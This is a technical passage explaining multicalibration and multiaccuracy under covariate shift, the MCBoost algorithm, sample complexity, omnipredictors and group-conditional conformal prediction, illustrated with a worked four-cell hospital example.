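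Ridge regression on the features makes the residuals nearly uncorrelated with every linear function of the features, so it covers density ratios that are linear. The class in the theorem of Kim and colleagues is slightly different. If the analyst fits propensity scores by logistic regression, their odds are exponentials of linear functions. The difference is small for mild shifts. Suppose a single feature has a normal distribution, and its mean in the target is higher by b standard deviations. The best linear approximation to the density ratio then has a root-mean-square error of √(exp(b²) − 1 − b²), which is 0.06 for b = 0.3 but 0.85 for b = 1.

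A decision tree splits the population using yes-or-no questions about the features and predicts one value for each resulting cell. As an auditor, it covers ratios that are roughly constant within the cells, including interactions between features. In tests on voting data, Kim and colleagues found that how well the auditor matches the shift matters a good deal. Ye and Li advise building the audit class around the likely shifts if the analyst knows them, and otherwise using trees as the safer default.

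Standard tree-fitting algorithms choose one split at a time, so they may miss a pattern that two splits together would capture. If the residuals form a checkerboard, as they do after round 2 in the example, neither a first split on age nor one on place reduces the error. When MCBoost stops, the analyst therefore knows only that this auditor found nothing, and a tree that captures a remaining pattern may still exist.

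The auditor also needs suitable features, because it cannot separate two groups if the data do not record what distinguishes them. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou found a subtler form of this problem with face photographs. They gave the auditor either the internal layers of the network it was auditing or a separate encoding, trained only to compress and reconstruct images. The separate encoding worked better, leaving an overall error rate of 3.9% on a small test set balanced by skin colour, against 4.3% and 5.1% for two of the network's own layers. The network had learned to keep information useful for its own predictions, which may exclude the information that reveals its mistakes.

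### What the iterations converge to

Ye and Li describe where the algorithm ends up if it runs forever on unlimited data. Let F be the *span* of the auditor, meaning all weighted sums of functions that it can return, together with the limits of such sums. For squared error, the predictors converge to

p∞ = p₀ + (projection of m − p₀ onto F)

p∞ is the predictor closest to the true mean m among those reachable by adding functions in F to the starting predictor. For other losses, the result holds with a Bregman divergence as the measure of distance. Ye and Li assume that the successive corrections shrink fast enough for the sequence to converge.

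The remaining error m − p∞ is uncorrelated with every function in F, so the limit is multiaccurate over all of F and not only over the functions that the auditor tried. How much larger F is depends on the auditor. If the auditor fits constants for a fixed list of groups, F contains only combinations of those constants. F is much larger if the auditor fits *decision stumps*, which are trees with a single split. One stump on age distinguishes two age bands, a sum of k stumps can distinguish k + 1, and a sum of enough stumps can approximate any reasonable function of age. Sums of stumps cannot express an interaction between age and place, so the checkerboard is outside F unless the auditor fits deeper trees.

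If the buckets are based on the current predictions, F depends on the path the algorithm takes, so the analyst cannot write down the protected class in advance.

The larger class comes at a price when the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. Ye and Li assume that the auditor has an *edge*, κ. In every round, the function it picks must achieve at least a fraction κ of the largest normalised violation available anywhere in F. If the algorithm stops at tolerance α, then with enough data, and with high probability,

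| Eₛ[h(X) · (Y − p(X))] | ≤ (2α/κ) · √Eₛ[h(X)²] for every h in F

The edge κ can be small. If the error is spread evenly over 100 uncorrelated audit functions, each function alone achieves only a tenth of the violation of their sum. κ is then at most 0.1, and the bound is at least 20α for a function with a root-mean-square size of 1. The protection still covers all of F, but it may be weak for functions that can only be written as a sum of many audit functions.

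The square root in the bound makes the normalised rule stricter for small groups than the plain definition of multiaccuracy. For a group that makes up 5% of the source, a normalised violation of at most 0.01 limits the average error to 0.01/√0.05, or about 0.045, whereas the plain definition with the same tolerance allows 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

### Speed and early stopping

The edge also determines how fast the algorithm converges. For smooth losses, Ye and Li prove that the excess loss over the limit after B rounds is at most a constant divided by κ²B. For losses that are not smooth, they prove only a rate of 1/√B. For squared error, the excess shrinks much faster, by a fixed proportion every round. Their constants give a reduction of at least κ²/4 per round, and the calculation with ρ² above improves this to κ². With κ = 0.5, the excess falls by at least a quarter per round, so 17 rounds reduce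 it more than a hundredfold.

With unlimited data, multicalibration involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, as Kim and colleagues write, because every correction lowers the squared error. Ye and Li find a trade-off in finite samples. They simulated an outcome that depends on seven features, started from a linear model and audited it with trees, using either one or four groups and up to four buckets. The squared error on new data fell at first, but rose again after too many rounds as the auditor began to fit noise. Dividing the data into more groups and buckets improved calibration but slightly increased the error, because each cell contained fewer records. At its best, MCBoost had a lower squared error than the starting model but a higher one than ordinary boosting, which is designed only for accuracy.

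The best stopping point depended mainly on the sum of the step sizes, and it came later in larger samples. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data to choose the number of rounds, worked well in all settings. Rules that stop training after several rounds without improvement did slightly worse, because they set aside extra data for monitoring. An analyst who stops early to improve accuracy may stop while ρ is still above α. The guarantee then holds only with the larger value that ρ has reached.

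### How much data it takes

Checking one audit function to within α takes on the order of 1/α² records. Checking many at once takes more, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the size of the class. For example, the 20,050 adults in NHANES are enough to check a fixed predictor against 1,000 functions with values between −1 and 1 to within about 0.033, with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. For a million functions, the margin is 0.042. For infinite classes, the *VC dimension* d replaces the logarithm. It is the largest number of points that the functions in a class can label in every possible way, and for linear functions it roughly equals the number of features.

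Training needs more data than a single check because the predictor changes after every round. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou draw new records each time, which takes roughly d/α⁴ records over up to about 1/α² rounds. Ye and Li reuse the same records and estimate that about d/α² are needed, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their argument bounds the sampling error as if each round's predictor were fixed in advance, but after the first update the predictor depends on the same records used to test it. The higher figure is therefore safer, although Kim, Ghorbani and Zou mention that adding noise to the audits can make some reuse valid.

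Recent work on multicalibration uses a demanding measure of error. It adds up each group's absolute errors across all levels of the prediction and requires the total for the worst group to be at most ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that 1/ε³ records are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, which is on the order of a million for ε = 0.01. The original 2017 multicalibration algorithm was guaranteed to work with about 1/ε⁷ records, converted to the same measure. Calibration without groups takes only about 1/ε² records, since one can predict the overall average for everybody.

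The proof of the lower bound uses a population with roughly 1/ε kinds of people and a small collection of groups, chosen so that a multicalibrated predictor must be nearly right for almost every kind. Each kind then needs about 1/ε² records, which gives the third power. Fewer records are enough when the list of groups is fixed and short, because k groups divide the population into at most 2ᵏ cells, and predicting every cell's average takes about 2ᵏ/ε² records in total.

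These figures are for an algorithm that can go through the audit class one function at a time. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies the more realistic case in which the class is too large to list, and the algorithm can only use a fitting procedure that returns the function that best matches some weighted data. The paper gives an algorithm that needs about d/ε³ records and proves that, for large d, no method with this kind of access can do substantially better. An algorithm that can go through the class needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² records. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first algorithm needs 100,000 records and the second needs 11,000.

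### Measuring a finished predictor

A hospital that receives a predictor from elsewhere can check it for multiaccuracy before using it. The hospital runs the auditor on new labelled records from the source to see whether any function correlates with the residuals. This takes one fit for positive correlations and one for negative ones.

Multicalibration in the summed measure is harder to check. The same audit function must be used at all levels of the prediction, but the errors may be positive at some levels and negative at others, and the measure counts both. A direct search must try every pattern of signs, which takes 2ᵐ fits for m levels. Okoroafor shows that even approximating the error well can be NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast in the worst case), including for classes in which a single fit is quick. For some classes, it is therefore easier to train a multicalibrated predictor than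 to measure the error of a given one. The stricter *swap* version allows a different audit function at each level, so it takes only 2m fits. Its error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a predictor with a low swap error also passes the ordinary check. But estimating the swap error can require more records.

Noise is the other difficulty. Among a thousand subgroups, a few small ones will look badly miscalibrated by chance, even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) propose a metric that accounts for this. Within each subgroup, they sort people by predicted probability and find the interval of predictions over which the errors add up to the largest total, so they don't need buckets. They divide this total by its standard deviation under perfect calibration, take the largest result over all subgroups, and rescale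 it so that the total for the whole population keeps its original value. If the analyst has no list of subgroups, their software generates one by splitting the data at random along the features, down to subgroups of about ten people.

One test of the metric used a model that predicts which of 134,094 Californian households own a tablet computer. Before recalibration, the error was 0.057 both for the whole population and for the worst subgroup. Recalibrating the model on the whole population reduced the error for that population to 0.004, about what noise alone would produce, but the multicalibration metric was still 0.017. Without the division by the standard deviation, the metric would have risen from 0.41 to 0.53 after recalibration, because it would mostly have measured noise in tiny subgroups.

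The division also gives small subgroups less weight, roughly in proportion to the square root of their size. This helps find errors that are clearly real, but a small group can still have a large error when the score is good. If the target consists mostly of such a group, the hospital should also check the predictor's average error within it, with a confidence interval.

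## Proof that calibration and low error can survive the shift

A predictor can give the correct average for a target and still be wrong at every level of its predictions. The additive fit to the four cells is correct on average in the target, but the outcome occurs in 90% of the people with prediction 0.85 and in only 50% of those with prediction 0.55. These errors cancel in the average, so they do not matter to a health authority that only wants a mortality figure. But a doctor who treats everybody with a predicted risk above 52% would wrongly treat old people in the city, whose true risk is 50%.

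The doctor needs a predictor calibrated in the target. A calibrated predictor has the correct average, since its errors cancel within each level and so in total. A correct average does not guarantee calibration, because it imposes only one equation, while calibration imposes one for each level.

### Calibration in the target

The reweighting identity applies to any part of the population defined by features. The prediction p(X) depends only on the features, so it also applies to the people with prediction v:

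Eₜ[ (Y − v) · 1{p(X) = v} ] = Eₛ[ w(X) · (Y − v) · 1{p(X) = v} ]

The right side is the multicalibration audit with w as the audit function. If it is zero at every level, the left side is too, and p is calibrated in the target. The argument also works in reverse, so a predictor calibrated in the target must pass this audit in the source.

A tolerance of α at each level still allows large average errors at levels that are rare in the target, as it does for small groups. The *calibration error* is the sum of the absolute values of the left side over all levels, so it is at most kα if there are k levels. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, use the fact that this sum is the same in the target as in the source with weights w. They credit Kim and colleagues with observing that calibration survives a shift when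 the audit class contains the density ratio.

The class has to contain the whole ratio, including any part that varies within a level. Suppose an analyst of the four-cell population audits only for age and arrives at a predictor that assigns 0.2 to the young and 0.7 to the old. These are the true averages of the two age groups in the source, so the predictor is multicalibrated over age with α = 0. In the target, which has shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the averages become

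young: (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30) / 0.3 ≈ 0.233

old: (0.3 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.90) / 0.7 ≈ 0.729

Both predictions are now about three points too low. The target has more old people, which would do no harm by itself, but it also has more rural people within each age group, and they have higher risks. Auditing the source data with the true ratio detects the problem. The audit gives 0.01 at level 0.2 and 0.02 at level 0.7, which add up to a calibration error of 0.03.

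For a predictor that is calibrated in the source, the error at each level has a simple form. Subtracting v makes the average of Y − v zero within the level, so the weighted average is a covariance:

Eₜ[ Y | p(X) = v ] − v = Covₛ( w(X), m(X) | p(X) = v ) / Eₛ[ w(X) | p(X) = v ]

Among the young, the covariance between the ratio and the true mean is 0.02 and the average ratio is 0.6, so the error is 0.02/0.6, or about 0.033. The predictor therefore stays calibrated at a given level after the shift exactly when the ratio and the true mean are uncorrelated at that level.

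This can happen in two ways. The ratio may be constant within every level, as it would be if the target had more old people but the same mix of city and country in each age group. Ordinary calibration is then enough. Or the true mean may vary within a level for reasons unrelated to the shift. Suppose half the people in each of the four cells smoke, in both populations. Smokers have a risk five points above their cell's average, and non-smokers five points below it. A predictor that assigns each cell its average is wrong about every individual's risk, but it is calibrated in both populations. It would not be calibrated in a target with more smokers.

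### Multicalibration in the target

A hospital may also want its predictions to be calibrated separately for women, for diabetics or for some other group. Adding an audit function c to both sides of the identity gives

Eₜ[ c(X) · (Y − v) · 1{p(X) = v} ] = Eₛ[ w(X) · c(X) · (Y − v) · 1{p(X) = v} ]

Auditing c in the target is therefore the same as auditing w·c in the source. If the audit class C is *closed* under multiplication by w, meaning that it contains w·c whenever it contains c, then a predictor that is multicalibrated over C in the source is also multicalibrated over C in the target, with the same tolerance.

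Some classes are closed under a useful range of shifts. If C consists of all functions that are constant on a fixed list of cells, multiplying one by a ratio that is also constant on those cells gives another function in C. Exponentials of linear functions, which are the odds of a logistic regression, are closed under multiplication because their exponents add. Linear functions are not, since the product of two linear functions is quadratic. Decision trees of a fixed depth aren't closed either, since multiplying a tree of depth two by a ratio described by a tree of depth three can give a tree of depth five.

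Closure under multiplication by w is also more than a single shift requires. If C contains c, closure means it must also contain w²·c, w³·c and so on. If w reaches 10, then w³ reaches 1,000, and it is very hard to keep such a function's average error below a fixed tolerance. For a single shift, it is enough to choose the groups that matter in the target and audit the products w·c for those groups in the source.

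Ye and Li state their transfer theorem in this form and allow for a ratio w that the class can only approximate. Suppose p passes the audit with tolerance α for every product ŵ·c of a candidate ratio ŵ and a function c in C. The proof for averages then applies with c · (Y − p) in place of Y − p. If the functions in C are group indicators and outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, p is multiaccurate over C in the target, with a tolerance of α plus the average distance Eₛ|w − ŵ| from w to the nearest candidate. Replacing c by c·1{p(X) = v} gives the version with levels.

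The theorem uses the root-mean-square distance, multiplied by a constant that depends on the root-mean-square sizes of c and of the expected errors. Assuming only that these sizes are limited is too weak, because the proof has to bound the average of (w − ŵ) · c · (Y − p), and limits on the root-mean-square sizes of three functions do not limit the average of their product. For example, a function equal to 10 for 1% of people and 0 for everyone else has a root-mean-square size of 1, but its cube averages 10. The result holds if the audit functions and errors are themselves bounded, as they are for groups and probabilities.

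Combining 1,000 candidate ratios with 100 groups gives 100,000 products to check, but the amount of data needed depends more on the size of the weights than on the number of products. If the products can be ten times as large as the group indicators, Hoeffding's inequality requires 100 times as many records for the same tolerance.

### Calibrated but inaccurate

A calibrated predictor can be inaccurate. The table compares the additive fit with the age-only predictor. The last two rows give the average squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, which is the part of the squared error that a better predictor could remove.

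| | Additive fit | Age only |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the average in the target | 0 | 0.03 |
| Calibration error in the source | 0.05 | 0 |
| Calibration error in the target | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Squared distance from the true mean in the source | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| Squared distance from the true mean in the target | 0.0025 | 0.031 |

The age-only predictor is better calibrated in both populations, but its squared distance from the truth is at least ten times as large.

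Calibration does limit one kind of error. Suppose someone in the target tries to improve the predictor by relabelling its outputs, so that everybody with prediction v receives g(v) instead, with g(v) between 0 and 1. Expanding the square gives

Eₜ[ (Y − g(p))² ] ≥ Eₜ[ (Y − p)² ] − 2 · (calibration error in the target)

Wu and colleagues prove this inequality in a more general setting that also covers concept shift. For the age-only predictor, the best relabelling replaces 0.2 with 0.233 and 0.7 with 0.729, which lowers the squared error by only 0.0009. Almost all of the remaining 0.031 comes from ignoring place, which relabelling can't correct because it can't separate people who have the same prediction.

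### When multicalibration implies low error

To rule out this kind of error, the audit class must contain functions that can tell apart people with the same prediction but different risks. Wu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the squared error under covariate shift. They consider a set of possible targets and a predictor with k different output values. Their audit class H contains a·h + b for all numbers a and b whenever it contains h. For a small number γ, they make two assumptions:

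- **Closure.** If h is in H and w is the density ratio of a target in the set, then w·h is in H.
- **Weak learning.** Take any target in the set, and any group G that makes up more than γ/k of it. If predicting the true mean m(x) for each member of G gives a squared error more than γ below that of the best single number for G, then some function in H also beats that number by more than γ.

The audit is on the source and uses the functions in H with values between −1 and 1. For each of them it requires

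Σᵥ Pₛ(p = v) · ( Eₛ[ h(X) · (Y − v) | p(X) = v ] )² ≤ γ⁶ / (256k²)

The theorem states that the squared error of p is then within 3γ of the lowest possible value in every target in the set.

The proof first transfers the audit to the target and then shows that a predictor that passes it there must be accurate. To transfer it, Wu and colleagues replace the squares with absolute values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of absolute errors is at most the square root of the sum above, which is γ³/(16k). Closure and the identity for w·h then transfer this bound to the target, a step they credit to lecture notes by Aaron Roth. The squares could not be transferred directly because a level's squared error in the target has the average ratio at that level in its denominator, so it can become large at levels that are rare in the target. In the target, the absolute errors bound the squared ones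 because no error exceeds 1.

The second half comes from *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023). A simple version of the argument, for functions h with values between −1 and 1, goes as follows. Take a level v that contains more than γ/k of the target, and suppose that the true mean beats the best single number there by more than γ. By weak learning, some h in H does so too, and it also beats v, which is no better than the best number. Since

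(h − Y)² = (v − Y)² − 2(h − v)(Y − v) + (h − v)²

the average of (h − v)(Y − v) at this level must exceed γ/2. The function (h − v)/2 belongs to H and has values between −1 and 1. Its average error at this level exceeds γ/4, so the level contributes more than (γ/k) · (γ/4)² = γ³/(16k) to the sum of squares. But this is the bound that the predictor satisfies in the target, so there can be no such level.

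At every level with more than γ/k of the target, predicting the true mean therefore lowers the squared error by at most γ compared with the best single number. The smaller levels together contain at most γ of the target, so they add at most γ to the squared error. The difference between v and the best number for its level adds less than γ, because H contains the constant function 1, which makes p nearly calibrated in the target. The total is less than 3γ.

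The age-only predictor shows why both assumptions are needed. Let H consist of all functions of age. This class is closed under shifts in age but not under the shift in the example, and the predictor lost its calibration there. H also fails the weak-learning condition for any γ below 0.01. Among the young, the true means beat the prediction 0.2 by 0.01, but no function of age can beat it at all. As a result, the predictor passes every audit perfectly and still has an avoidable squared error of 0.025 in the source, without any shift. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* proves that this is unavoidable, since approximate multicalibration over a class implies nearly optimal accuracy if and only if the class satisfies a condition of this kind. (If the data did not record place, 0.2 and 0.7 would be the best possible predictions, but the change in the share of rural people would no longer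 be a covariate shift.)

Adding place to the class restores weak learning more easily than closure. An additive function of age and place can match the true means exactly on any three of the four cells, and across all four it achieves a gain of 0.085 out of a possible 0.0875. Additive functions therefore satisfy the weak-learning condition in the source for every γ below 0.085. But they are not closed, because multiplying an additive ratio by an additive function creates an interaction between age and place.

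The theorem is valuable for identifying what the audit class must contain, but its constants are far too strict for practical use. With γ = 0.01 and ten levels, the squared error may exceed the optimum by 0.03, and the audit must bring the sum of absolute errors below about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, verifying this would take more than 10¹⁶ records. Even this tolerance is slightly too loose, because the proof applies the audit to w·h, which can exceed 1 in size although h does not. If w can be as large as W, one has to divide w·h by W first, and the tolerance for the squared errors must then be W² times smaller.

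### Candidate predictors as audit functions

Deng and colleagues reach low error by a more direct route. Under covariate shift, the average of Y given the features is m in both populations, so

Eₜ[ (p − m)² ] = Eₜ[ (p − m) · (p − Y) ] = Eₛ[ w · (p − m) · (p − Y) ]

The squared distance from the truth in the target is therefore an audit on the source, with w·(p − m) as the audit function. The analyst doesn't know w or m, so the audit class uses candidates for both. It consists of the functions c·(p − q), where c is a candidate ratio and q belongs to a class Q of candidate regression functions, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. If the candidates include w and m, a predictor that passes all these audits has a squared distance of at most α from the truth in the target. If they don't include both, Deng and colleagues add a term to this bound that depends on how far the nearest candidates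 are from w and m. They assume that the propensity scores are bounded away from zero, which keeps the weights bounded.

Having a good approximation of m in Q is a strong requirement, since an analyst who had one could hope to find it by ordinary regression. But the same audits also give a guarantee that does not need it. For any q in Q,

(q − Y)² = (p − Y)² − 2(p − q)(p − Y) + (p − q)²

Averaging over a target whose ratio is among the candidates, the middle term is at most 2α in size and the last is never negative. Hence

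Eₜ[ (p − Y)² ] ≤ Eₜ[ (q − Y)² ] + 2α

The predictor is nearly as accurate as the candidate that happens to be best in that target, even if every candidate is wrong.

This matters because which wrong model fits best depends on the population. In the four-cell population, the additive function that fits the target best has a squared distance of 0.0019 from the true means, and the one that fits the source best has 0.0025. An analyst with target data could find the better one by weighted regression, as Shimodaira recommended. Without target data, a predictor that passes the audits for all additive candidates paired with each of a range of ratios matches the best additive fit in each corresponding target to within 2α.

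These audits are closely related to multicalibration. The audit function w·(p − q) is the difference between w·p and w·q. Calibration in the target ensures that p passes the audit for w·p, since p is constant within a level, and multiaccuracy over the products w·q ensures that it passes for w·q. Auditing the difference directly is a weaker requirement, but the audit functions then change whenever the algorithm updates p.

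### One predictor for many decisions

Squared error is only one measure of a prediction's usefulness. Suppose a follow-up visit costs a hospital r and a missed case costs it 1. The hospital should follow up with patients whose risk exceeds r, but r differs between hospitals. Gopalan and others introduced the term *omnipredictor* for a single predictor from which every user can derive a nearly optimal decision rule for their own *loss*, a measure of how bad each outcome of a decision is. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) shows how to make such a predictor work across a class of shifted populations.

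Their proof compares the actual loss of a rule with the loss that the predictor implies, which is what the rule would cost if outcomes really occurred with the predicted probabilities. Let f be the rule that is best according to the predictor, and let h be any rival rule in some class. Suppose that actual and implied losses differ by at most ε for both rules. Then

actual loss of f ≤ implied loss of f + ε ≤ implied loss of h + ε ≤ actual loss of h + 2ε

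The middle step holds because f is the best rule according to the predictor.

For a yes-or-no outcome, each comparison of actual with implied loss is an audit. In the hospital example, the outcome affects the loss only for patients without a follow-up visit, so the audit function is the indicator of the group that a rule leaves out. The rule based on f leaves out everyone with a prediction of at most r, so calibration is enough for every r at once. For the rival rules, the predictor must be multiaccurate over the groups they leave out.

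In a shifted population, each of these functions is multiplied by the density ratio w(x). Kim and Perdomo treat w(x) times the loss as a new loss and apply the same proof to it. Every target can use the same decision rule, because w(x) multiplies the loss of every option for a given patient by the same number, which doesn't change which option has the lowest loss. A hospital can therefore apply the predictor without knowing how its population differs from the source, provided that its density ratio is in the class.

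With r = 0.25, the age-only predictor leads to follow-up visits for the old but not for the young. The predictor implies that this rule costs 0.235 per person in the target, but it actually costs 0.245 because the young have a higher risk there than predicted. A rule that leaves out only young people in the city would cost 0.235, but the predictor implies a cost of 0.245. These two errors of 0.01 make the worse rule look better.

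Kim and Perdomo prove their result for a harder setting, in which the decision can change the outcome. For example, a school district predicts which pupils will fail to graduate and then helps them. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. The predictor therefore has to give a probability for each combination of person and decision. A simple model can miss the decision's effects entirely. Suppose there are two kinds of people and two possible decisions, and each decision helps one kind and harms the other by the same amount. A logistic regression without an interaction term then predicts one half for everybody, whatever the decision, even though the right decision would make a large difference to each person.

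Training such a predictor requires data with randomly assigned decisions. Checking a fixed predictor for two decisions and a million pairs of losses and rules to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 56,000 records by Kim and Perdomo's bound. Weights of up to 10 raise this to 5.6 million, because they can make the largest loss 10 times larger and the bound grows with the square of that loss. The maximum size of the predictor also grows with the square of the largest weight.

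The guarantee extends to mixtures of covered populations with the same error. If the density ratios for two hospitals' patients are both in the class, the guarantee also holds for a clinic that draws patients from the two in any proportion. Kim and Perdomo's guarantee does not cover population changes that the predictions themselves cause, such as families moving to a district because it helps pupils predicted to be at risk. The density ratio would then depend on the decision rule, but the proof needs a class of ratios fixed before training.

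## Prediction sets: group coverage and coverage under reweighting

A hospital planning its beds wants to know how long each patient will stay. A single predicted number does not show how far off it might be. A *prediction set* is a range of outcomes, such as 3 to 11 days, that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability, often 90%. The actual probability that it does is its *coverage*. Coverage can fail in a new population for the same reason an average can. If the sets mostly miss one kind of patient, coverage falls in any population where such patients are more common than in the source. An audit on source data can also protect against this if it checks missed outcomes instead of residuals.

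### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds prediction sets around any predictor. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) describes a common version, split conformal prediction, in three steps.

1. Train a predictor μ on one part of the data and choose a *conformity score* s(x, y), which is small when the outcome y fits the prediction for x. A common choice is the absolute error |y − μ(x)|.
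2. Compute the scores of the n records in the other part, the *calibration set*. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new patient with features x, return every y whose score s(x, y) is at most the threshold. With absolute errors, this is the range μ(x) plus or minus the threshold.

In the formulas for prediction sets, α is the permitted share of misses, not the tolerance of an audit.

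If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration records, the n + 1 scores are in random order. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration records and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score and the coverage is exactly 90%. With fewer than nine records, k is larger than n, and only an unlimited set can guarantee 90%. These guarantees hold for any data distribution and any predictor μ, although a bad predictor leads to wide sets.

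This coverage is an average over the whole population. In an example with the four cells from before (young and old people in the city and in the country, each a quarter of the source), the outcome is length of stay, and the absolute errors in each cell are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The maximum is 5 days for young people in the city, 13.3 days for old people in the country and 10 days for the other two cells. With unlimited calibration data, split conformal prediction uses a threshold of 9.4 days for everybody. The sets cover all young people in the city but only 71% of old people in the country. In the target with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, overall coverage falls from 90% to 86%.

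Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, split the coverage error within a group into three parts. These come from learning the score imperfectly, from having few calibration records, and from the mismatch between the threshold used and the one the group needs. Only the mismatch matters in this example, and more calibration data would not reduce it.

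### Coverage in groups and coverage under shift

Let C(x) be the prediction set for features x, and let 1{Y ∈ C(X)} be 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, ask for sets that satisfy

Eₛ[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every function f in a class F. This is multiaccuracy with the coverage error in place of Y − p(X). Deng and colleagues proposed the same condition at about the same time, but analysed it for unlimited data. If F contains only the constant function 1, the condition is ordinary coverage. If F contains all functions, it requires coverage of 1 − α for every x separately, which no method can guarantee from a finite sample with useful sets.

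Suppose f is the density ratio w of some target. Under covariate shift, the chance that C(x) contains the outcome is the same in both populations for each x, so the reweighting identity applies:

Pₜ(Y ∈ C(X)) = Eₛ[ w(X) · 1{Y ∈ C(X)} ] = (1 − α) · Eₛ[w(X)] = 1 − α

The last step holds because a density ratio averages to 1 over the source. The sets therefore have the right coverage in every target whose density ratio is in F.

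For a list of groups G₁, …, Gₖ, which may overlap, correct coverage in each group is equivalent to correct coverage under every reweighting that combines them. To prove one direction, suppose that coverage is exactly 1 − α in every group, and let f = β₁·1{G₁} + … + βₖ·1{Gₖ}. Then

Eₛ[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = Σⱼ βⱼ · Pₛ(Gⱼ) · (coverage in Gⱼ − (1 − α)) = 0

If f is never negative and its source average is positive, dividing it by that average gives a density ratio, so coverage in the corresponding target is 1 − α. For the other direction, let f be the indicator of one group Gⱼ. The condition becomes Pₛ(Gⱼ) · (coverage in Gⱼ − (1 − α)) = 0, so coverage in that group is 1 − α.

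In the hospital example, a threshold of 4.7 days, plus 3.9 days for old people and another 3.9 days for people who live in rural areas, gives correct coverage in all four groups.

| Cell | Largest error (days) | Coverage with one threshold of 9.4 days | Threshold by group (days) | Coverage with thresholds by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, city | 5 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| Young, rural | 10 | 0.94 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
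| Old, city | 10 | 0.94 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| Old, rural | 13.3 | 0.71 | 12.5 | 0.94 |

No cell has exactly 90% coverage, but the young, the old, city people and rural people all do. In the target with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, coverage is

0.1 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.90

because the density ratio is a combination of the groups. A target made up only of the two middle cells has a ratio of 2 in those cells and 0 in the others. No combination of the four groups gives this ratio, and coverage there is 86%. The single threshold happens to do better in that target, with 94%, so correct coverage in groups does not mean better coverage in every population.

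Many methods guarantee coverage of *at least* 1 − α, not exactly 1 − α. Such a guarantee carries over only to combinations of group indicators with non-negative coefficients, since a negative coefficient turns excess coverage in a group into a shortfall. For example, suppose an analyst checks only the whole population and the old, who make up half of it. If coverage is 100% among the old and 80% among the young, it is at least 90% in both groups checked. But the indicator of the young equals the constant 1 minus the indicator of the old, and a target population of only young people has 80% coverage. Adding the young to the list of groups would reveal the problem.

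### Thresholds that vary by group

When groups do not overlap, an analyst can calibrate each one separately, as *With Malice Towards None* (2019) recommends. But an old person in a rural area belongs to two groups, which may need different thresholds. Using the larger threshold is safe but makes prediction sets larger than necessary. In the example, separate calibration gives thresholds of 8 days for young people and for city people, and 10.6 days for old people and for rural people. Using the larger threshold covers every young person and every city person, but only 80% of old rural people.

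Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, propose a method without this waste, called BatchGCP. It starts from any threshold function t₀(x) and adds one number for each group that a person belongs to:

t(x) = t₀(x) + Σⱼ λⱼ · 1{x ∈ Gⱼ}

The method chooses all the λⱼ together by minimising the average *pinball loss* over the calibration set. For a score S and a threshold t, this loss is (1 − α)(S − t) if S is above t, and α(t − S) otherwise. With α = 0.1, a score above the threshold adds nine times as much loss per unit of distance as a score below it.

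Minimizing this loss gives correct coverage because its slope is the coverage error. Suppose the sets cover 86% of a group, and the analyst raises the group's threshold by a small amount δ. The 14% with scores above the threshold lower the average loss by 0.14 × 0.9δ = 0.126δ, and the other 86% raise it by 0.86 × 0.1δ = 0.086δ. The average loss therefore falls by 0.04δ, which is the shortfall from 90% coverage times δ. At the minimum, changing a group's threshold can't reduce the loss, so every group has coverage of exactly 1 − α, at least with unlimited data and continuous scores. Similarly, the slope of squared error is the average residual, which is why least squares passes the audit for every feature in the regression. Jung and colleagues therefore call the property *quantile multiaccuracy*. BatchGCP would find the thresholds by group shown in the table.

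Prediction sets can have correct coverage in every group without being sensible. A method could return an empty set for a random tenth of patients and an unlimited set for the rest, and it would have 90% coverage in every group. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues also require 90% coverage among the members of each group who receive the same threshold. This requirement is the counterpart of multicalibration, with levels of the threshold in place of levels of the prediction. It also protects against shifts that depend on the threshold, such as a shift towards patients whose length of stay is hard to predict.

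Their second algorithm, BatchMVP, works towards this condition iteratively. It rounds the thresholds to a grid. In each round, it finds the combination of group and threshold value with the largest product of population share and squared coverage error. It then moves the threshold of those people to the grid value that brings their coverage closest to 1 − α. In the example, with the whole population as one of the groups, the first correction raises the shared threshold of the two middle cells from 8.6 to 9 days, which gives them 90% coverage. Two more corrections lower the other thresholds from 4.7 to 4.5 days and from 12.5 to 12 days, after which all four cells have 90% coverage.

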